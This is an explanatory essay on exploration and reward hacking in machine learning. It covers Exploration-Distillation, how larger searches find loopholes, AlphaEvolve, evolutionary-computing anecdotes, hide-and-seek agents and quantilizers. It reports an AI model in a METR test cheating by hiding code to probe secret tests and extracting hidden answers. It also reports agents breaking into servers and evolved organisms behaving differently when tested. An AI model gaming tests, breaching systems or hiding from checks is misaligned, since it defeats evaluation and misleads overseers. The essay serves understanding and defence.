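### Keeping the explorer separate

A bonus can improve exploration and still damage the model. A mathematics reward covers only a small part of what a language model knows, so it will not reflect any damage that the search for novelty does to the rest. Punjwani and Goldblum tested this by adding a novelty bonus directly to the reward in DAPO, a variant of GRPO. They report that the trained model scored below its base model on tests of general knowledge, logic and following instructions. They describe the drops as modest but suspect that longer training would make them worse.

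Their alternative, Exploration-Distillation, uses two copies of the model:

1. An *explorer* trains with a bonus for novelty, which they measure by random network distillation on the network's internal activity. Only correct answers earn the bonus, because paying for all of them made training unstable.
2. A filter discards answers that are wrong, too long or repetitive, and keeps the shortest remaining answer to each problem, up to 500 in a round.
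3. A *student*, which starts from the same model as the explorer, learns to imitate these answers.
4. The student then trains with the ordinary reward for correctness. It can serve as the starting point for another round.

The explorer can become erratic without harming the student, because the student receives only the explorer's filtered answers. With the smallest model, the full procedure scored 52.8 per cent on AIME 2024, compared with 50.1 for DAPO. Removing either the filter or the final training stage lowered the score to about 49.8, so both seem to matter.

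With several explorers and rounds, Qwen3-4B reached a pass@1 of 66.5 per cent and a pass@64 of 87.6 per cent on five mathematics benchmarks. DAPO reached 62.6 and 81.1 per cent with the same number of reinforcement learning updates. If these figures hold up, the procedure improves both the model's first answer and the variety of its answers.

However, the published scores contain an unexplained pattern. The paper reports results for three models at seven values of k, or 21 scores per method. In all 21 cases, the score for DAPO with a direct novelty bonus is a quarter of the way from DAPO's score to the base model's, to within 0.01 of a point. The score for a DAPO run four times as long is halfway between ordinary DAPO and a single round of Exploration-Distillation, again to within 0.01. Separate training runs would almost never produce such regular scores. Until someone explains the pattern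 or repeats the experiment, these two sets of scores are not good evidence that a direct bonus lowers mathematics results, or that longer training fails to match Exploration-Distillation.

The pattern does not directly undermine the reported loss of general abilities, which comes from different tests. But that loss is a single result, and the paper shows it only in charts. A designer who adds any novelty bonus can check for the same loss by testing abilities that the reward does not cover, both before and after training.

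## Checking the solutions a wide search finds

An agent can earn a high reward with a solution its designer would not accept. The solutions that score well form the *rewarded set*, and the intended solutions form a smaller set inside it. For the cleaning robot described at the start, hiding the dirt, facing a clean wall and cleaning the floor are all in the rewarded set, but only cleaning the floor is intended.

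Most people would clean the floor without further instructions, because they know why somebody wants a clean room. An agent that lacks this knowledge has only the score to guide it, so it tends to keep whichever rewarded behaviour it finds first. This is usually the one its policy produces most often, which may not be the intended one.

Suppose an agent repairs a faulty sorting program by making random edits, and the tests check only whether the output is in order, which an empty list always is. If one edit in 1,000 makes the program return an empty list and one in a million makes it sort correctly, about 999 of every 1,000 edits that pass will return an empty list. An agent that starts from programs people have written would produce real repairs much more often. But the tests would still accept an empty list, so the agent would get the same reward for returning one as for sorting correctly.

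### How the size of the search matters

If each attempt has a one-in-1,000 chance of finding a loophole, 1,000 independent attempts have a 63 per cent chance of finding it at least once. This is the same formula used for pass@k. Large training runs make far more attempts than this, and a million attempts have the same 63 per cent chance of finding a one-in-a-million loophole.

A search that keeps its best-scoring attempt will select a loophole if the loophole scores higher than every legitimate solution. Suppose the values of legitimate solutions are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and each solution's score equals its value. The loophole gets the top score but has a value of 0.

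| Attempts | Chance of meeting the loophole | Average true value of the best-scoring attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.50 |
| 10 | 1% | 0.90 |
| 30 | 3% | 0.94 |
| 100 | 10% | 0.90 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 0.37 |
| 10,000 | over 99.99% | 0.00 |

A designer who saw only the scores would see them improve all the way down the table. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) calculates a similar rise and fall in true reward for a small set of possible outputs, some of which score too high. The true reward averages 0.31 when one output is drawn. Picking the best-scoring of several raises it to about 0.68, but it falls towards 0.10 as the number drawn grows into the thousands.

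### Discoveries in physics and mathematics

A wide search can also find good solutions that people would not have looked for. Scientific American's *AI Designs Quantum Physics Experiments beyond What Any Human Has Conceived* describes MELVIN, a program by the physicist Mario Krenn. He and his colleagues had tried for months to design an experiment that would entangle three photons in a particular way, so that measuring one would fix the results for the others. MELVIN combined lasers, crystals, beam splitters and other parts at random, calculated what each arrangement would produce, and found a working design within hours. Krenn then had the program add all useful arrangements to its list of parts so that later searches could build on them.

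In a later search, MELVIN had only two crystals, and Krenn expected entanglement of at most nine dimensions. One arrangement gave many more, and he first assumed that his program had a bug. He eventually worked out that the arrangement was equivalent to using more than two crystals with overlapping photon paths, an extension of a technique from the early 1990s. Another team, working with Krenn, later built a four-crystal version on a chip and collected data for more than 16 hours.

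Physicists disagreed about how original this was. Aephraim Steinberg, who had not worked on the project, knew of nobody who had thought of the generalisation in the intervening decades. Eric Cavalcanti considered such programs still far from having truly new ideas. Either way, a designer who rejected every result that looked wrong would have discarded this one.

Mathematics suits wide searches because checking a candidate is often much easier than finding it. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, applied Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve to 67 problems. AlphaEvolve keeps a population of computer programs. A language model rewrites some of the better ones, and a fixed program called the evaluator scores the results. In its usual mode, each evolved program itself searches for solutions within a time limit, such as 100 seconds, so one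 call to the language model can lead to a search through millions of candidates.

AlphaEvolve matched the best known result on most of the problems and improved on it in several. One improvement concerned *Kakeya sets*, which contain a complete line in every possible direction. The challenge is to make such a set as small as possible in a finite grid whose arithmetic wraps around after a prime number p. In three dimensions, AlphaEvolve found a construction with at most

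p³/4 + 7p²/8 − 1/8

points, for every prime that leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4. For p = 13, this is 697 of the grid's 2,197 points. The advance was small, since the earlier bound had the same two leading terms.

The evaluator scored each construction on many large primes, so a method that worked for only a few would score badly. Another AI system, Deep Think, derived a formula for the size of the set and a proof, and the researchers compared the formula with the actual sizes for several primes. In one case they used a third system, AlphaProof, to turn the proof into a form a computer could check completely. In four dimensions, the proof was too difficult for AlphaProof and there was no exact formula to compare, so the mathematicians checked the proof by hand.

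Even so, Georgiev and colleagues report a "cheating phenomenon", in which the system exploited flaws in the set-up instead of solving the problem. Some evaluators checked a condition only at separate points, although it had to hold everywhere. For example, suppose a function must never fall below zero and the evaluator tests it at 0, 0.01, 0.02 and so on. The function cos(200πx) would pass because it equals 1 at every tested point, even though it equals −1 halfway between them. The system also exploited unreliable answers from cheap language models that were part of the set-up.

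Human knowledge also helped on a related problem, where AlphaEvolve found only weak constructions until the researchers told it that a better one was possible, though not how to build it. It then improved at once and eventually matched the known result. Georgiev and colleagues think the system is best at finding combinations of standard ideas that nobody has had time to try, and is probably the wrong tool for problems that need a deep new insight.

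Other AI systems have since contributed to open problems. *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026) reports, for example, that the computer scientist Donald Knuth used Claude Opus 4.6 to find a general solution to a long-standing problem about routes through a network.

### Loopholes in simulated evolution

Researchers were collecting examples of reward hacking before language models could write programs. For *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), Lehman, Clune and colleagues asked specialists in evolutionary computing for cases that had surprised them. Evolutionary programs make altered copies of designs and usually keep those with the highest scores. These programs are not reinforcement learning agents, but a badly chosen score causes the same problem in both.

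In 1994, Karl Sims evolved simulated creatures and scored them by their average ground speed over ten seconds. He hoped they would evolve limbs or snake-like movements, but they became tall and rigid and fell over, which gave them a high speed for long enough to score well.

GenProg, which evolves repairs for faulty software, produced the empty list in the sorting example above. In another experiment, the score measured how closely a program's output matched a file of correct answers. One candidate deleted the file, and every program in the population then received a perfect score. When researchers limited the processor time a program could use, GenProg evolved programs that slept forever, because sleeping used none.

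A score can also leave out facts so obvious to experts that nobody states them. One search for better lenses produced a design twice as good as the best earlier ones, but it included a lens more than 20 metres thick. Another search, for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, placed all the atoms at the same point. The physicists corrected their model and reran the search, then ended the collaboration when the new results broke a different physical law.

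Lehman and colleagues selected 32 anecdotes from 90 submissions because they were surprising, so the collection shows many ways a score can fail but not how often scores fail. The researchers believe such failures are probably the most common kind of surprise in their field.

### Hide-and-seek

In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019), Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues found similar behaviour in reinforcement learning agents at OpenAI. They trained two teams to play hide-and-seek in a simulated world with movable boxes and ramps. The hiders had some time to prepare before the seekers could move. At each step, the hiders earned 1 point if no seeker could see any of them and lost 1 point otherwise. The seekers earned the opposite. The agents received no reward for touching the objects.

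At first, the hiders ran and the seekers chased them. After about 25 million games, the hiders began to build shelters from boxes and lock them in place. After another 75 million, the seekers learned to climb in with ramps, and the hiders soon responded by locking the ramps at the edge of the play area. The researchers expected progress to end there.

After 380 million games in total, the seekers found another way in. They climbed a locked ramp onto a box, held on to the box and "surfed" it to the shelter. This worked because the simulation let agents push themselves along even when they were off the ground. The hiders then learned to lock all the boxes before building.

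Whether surfing is reward hacking depends on what the designer wanted. It was a useful surprise in a study of how strategies develop, but it would be useless to someone training a real robot, which cannot drag along a box it is standing on. Baker and colleagues list it among the unwanted ways agents exploited small inaccuracies in the environment, along with some hiders leaving the play area behind a shield of boxes.

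The researchers also trained agents in this world with a curiosity reward instead of competition. When the bonus was based on counting only the positions of the boxes, an agent moved around and handled them a great deal. When the count also included details such as the boxes' rotation and speed, the agent moved them much less. A bonus from random network distillation did slightly better than counting when the agents had to take in every detail. Baker and colleagues conclude that competition led to behaviour closer to human skills, without anyone having to choose which details mattered.

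The evidence for this is limited. The researchers compared how far agents and boxes moved, which is only a rough measure of skill. They also tested the agents on five new tasks. On three of them, agents trained on hide-and-seek did slightly better than agents trained with curiosity or given no earlier training. The agents that learned more human-like skills, such as building shelters, still found unintended solutions by exploiting the physics.

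### Cheating by a current language model

Language models start with far more human knowledge than these agents, but they also find loopholes. In June, METR, which evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of software tasks (METR, 2026). It uses such tests to estimate a model's *time horizon*, the time a skilled person would need for a task that the model completes half the time.

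METR counted an attempt as cheating if the model exploited a bug in the test environment or used a method the task did not allow. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected a higher rate of cheating in this model than in any other public model it had tested with the same software.

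| How METR treated cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (its usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| By discarding those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The estimate rises more than twentyfold when cheating counts as success instead of failure. METR considers none of these figures a robust measure of what the model can do. It also notes that the wording of instructions can affect how often a model cheats. A lower cheating rate in a later model might not be reassuring, because that model might have learned to avoid detection. OpenAI had the right to approve the post before publication, but METR reports that the review did not change its conclusions.

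Such behaviour can also reach beyond the test environment. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test broke into the servers of the AI company Hugging Face.

### Three checks, then a repair

A designer can start by reading the highest-scoring solutions or watching them run. Peter Krcah evolved creatures to jump and saw some scores improve almost tenfold. When he watched those creatures, he found that they were somersaulting without jumping. In another project, a program for stopping aircraft on a carrier reached nearly perfect scores almost immediately. It applied so much force that the number became too large for the computer to store, and the simulator sometimes recorded the force as zero. Both cases, reported by Lehman and colleagues, suggest first checking the solutions whose scores improve suddenly.

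Solutions are easier to understand if the program simplifies them. According to Scientific American, MELVIN's successor THESEUS removes parts of a design until removing any more would spoil it. Krenn's group needed days or weeks to understand MELVIN's solutions, but could understand those from THESEUS almost at once. When there are too many solutions to read, statistics can help find the unusual ones. In hide-and-seek, a team's reward did not always improve when the team learned a new strategy, so the researchers tracked how often agents moved and locked each kind of object.

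The next check is to score the solution on *held-out tests*, which the search has never used. These should measure something that the original tests omitted. An empty list would pass any number of further tests of whether numbers are in order, but would fail a test of whether the output contains the same numbers as the input. The designer should also avoid using the held-out tests to choose among thousands of candidates, because that would make them part of the search, which would then be as likely to find a loophole in them as in the original tests.

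A held-out test can fail if the solution behaves differently during testing. In another case from the collection, Charles Ofria wanted to remove simulated organisms that had evolved to reproduce faster. He measured each new organism in a separate test environment with fixed inputs, and the organisms evolved to stop reproducing when they met those inputs. He then made the inputs random, but some organisms only sometimes performed the tasks that sped up their reproduction. An organism that performs those tasks half the time has a 50 per cent chance of passing one test, but only a 0.1 per cent chance of passing ten independent ones. Ofria eventually solved the problem by tracking reproduction in the real environment as well.

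If the solution passes, the designer can vary the environment. In another of the collected experiments, simulated agents had to learn which objects were safe to eat. They did well while ignoring what the objects looked like, because safe and poisonous objects always alternated. Putting the objects in random order showed that the agents had relied on this pattern. For a simulated robot, the designer can change the size of the time step, the interval at which the simulator recalculates the robot's movement. Some evolved soft robots moved by vibrating against the ground, which worked only because large time steps let them sink into it. A way of walking that doesn't exploit the simulator should still work when the time step is smaller.

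When a check fails, the designer has to repair the reward or the environment, run the search again and repeat the earlier checks. Sims, for example, let the creatures settle before measuring their speed. Krcah's somersaulting creatures resulted from a repair. He had first scored the height of a creature's centre of gravity, and some creatures scored highly by being tall towers that never moved. He then scored the height of the block that had started lowest, and the creatures flipped that block into the air.

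Repairs can take a long time if there are many loopholes. Suppose there are 100, and each failed solution reveals one of them, with all equally likely. After 100 failures, about 37 loopholes would still be unknown, and finding them all would take about 520 failures on average. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) proves that, for K separate kinds of bad output, the number of examples needed grows at least in proportion to K log K, even if every example is bad. If only one attempt in 1,000 revealed a loophole, the designer would need about 520,000 attempts on average to find all 100.

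### Limiting how hard the agent searches

These checks come too late if the agent has already taken an action with permanent effects. Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed reducing this danger by making the agent search less hard. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) introduces her design, the *quantilizer*. The quantilizer needs a *trusted distribution*, such as the actions a person might take, weighted by their likelihood. It ranks these actions by expected reward and picks one at random from the top fraction q, keeping their relative probabilities. It imitates the person when q = 1 and approaches an ordinary maximiser as q approaches zero.

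A quantilizer keeps only the top fraction q of the trusted distribution, which raises the probability of any action by a factor of at most 1/q. Its expected harm is therefore at most 1/q times that of the trusted distribution, even if nobody can specify what the harms are. MIRI's example is a system that trades shares without regard for whether it crashes the market. If a person's trades had a one-in-a-million chance of causing a crash, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 would have at most a 1 in 10,000 chance. A maximiser might cause a crash with certainty if that earned the most money.

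The earlier example, in which one attempt in 1,000 meets a worthless loophole with the top score, shows how the choice of q matters:

| Fraction q | Chance of choosing the loophole | Average score | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.1% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 10% | 1% | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| 1% | 10% | 0.996 | 0.90 |
| 0.1% | 100% | 1.00 | 0.00 |

*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the method to picking an apple at random from a large heap with one rotten apple. It also warns that reducing q can seem to improve performance until the agent fails, possibly suddenly. In the table, the score keeps rising as q falls, so the designer cannot use it to decide when to stop.

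A similar method can help when the observed reward is false in some situations. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) finds that an agent picking at random among high-reward options may give up much of the observed reward but often gets more true reward. The method's guarantee can be much weaker if the agent cannot stay in one high-reward state and has to spend time travelling between several.

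The restriction applies to rare discoveries as well as rare disasters. If a brilliant design has a one-in-a-million chance under the trusted distribution, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of choosing it on each try. A quantilizer would probably have missed MELVIN's strangest result. A wide search is the better choice when people can check a solution before anyone acts on it, as in mathematics. A quantilizer makes more sense when the agent has to act first and a mistake could be permanent.

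The method also depends on the trusted distribution being safe. If ordinary actions already have a 1 per cent chance of causing serious harm, the limit on that chance at q = 0.01 is 100 per cent, which gives no protection. In a second example from *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, the score overrated an output that was already common, and even mild selection lowered the true reward. MIRI adds that quantilizers do poorly when ordinary actions tend to have very good or very bad results.

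Repeated choices weaken the guarantee further. Suppose the trusted distribution in the corridor gives each of the four keys the same probability. A quantilizer that picks from the top quarter of the keys at each door always takes the highest-scoring key. Over 20 doors, it follows one of 1.1 trillion possible sequences, so its expected cost can be up to 1.1 trillion times that of the trusted distribution. If it instead picked from the top quarter of complete sequences, its expected cost could be at most four times that of the trusted distribution, but it would have to estimate the reward of whole sequences before trying any of them.

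A curiosity measure can also make a search more cautious. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) considers programs that pick the highest-scoring of several answers. It adapts random network distillation to penalise unfamiliar answers instead of rewarding them, because a score is less reliable for answers unlike those the scorer has seen. The paper proves that, in a simplified model, this does better than picking by score alone, but it does not present the model as a realistic description of language models. The penalty would also count against a correct answer that was unlike any earlier one.
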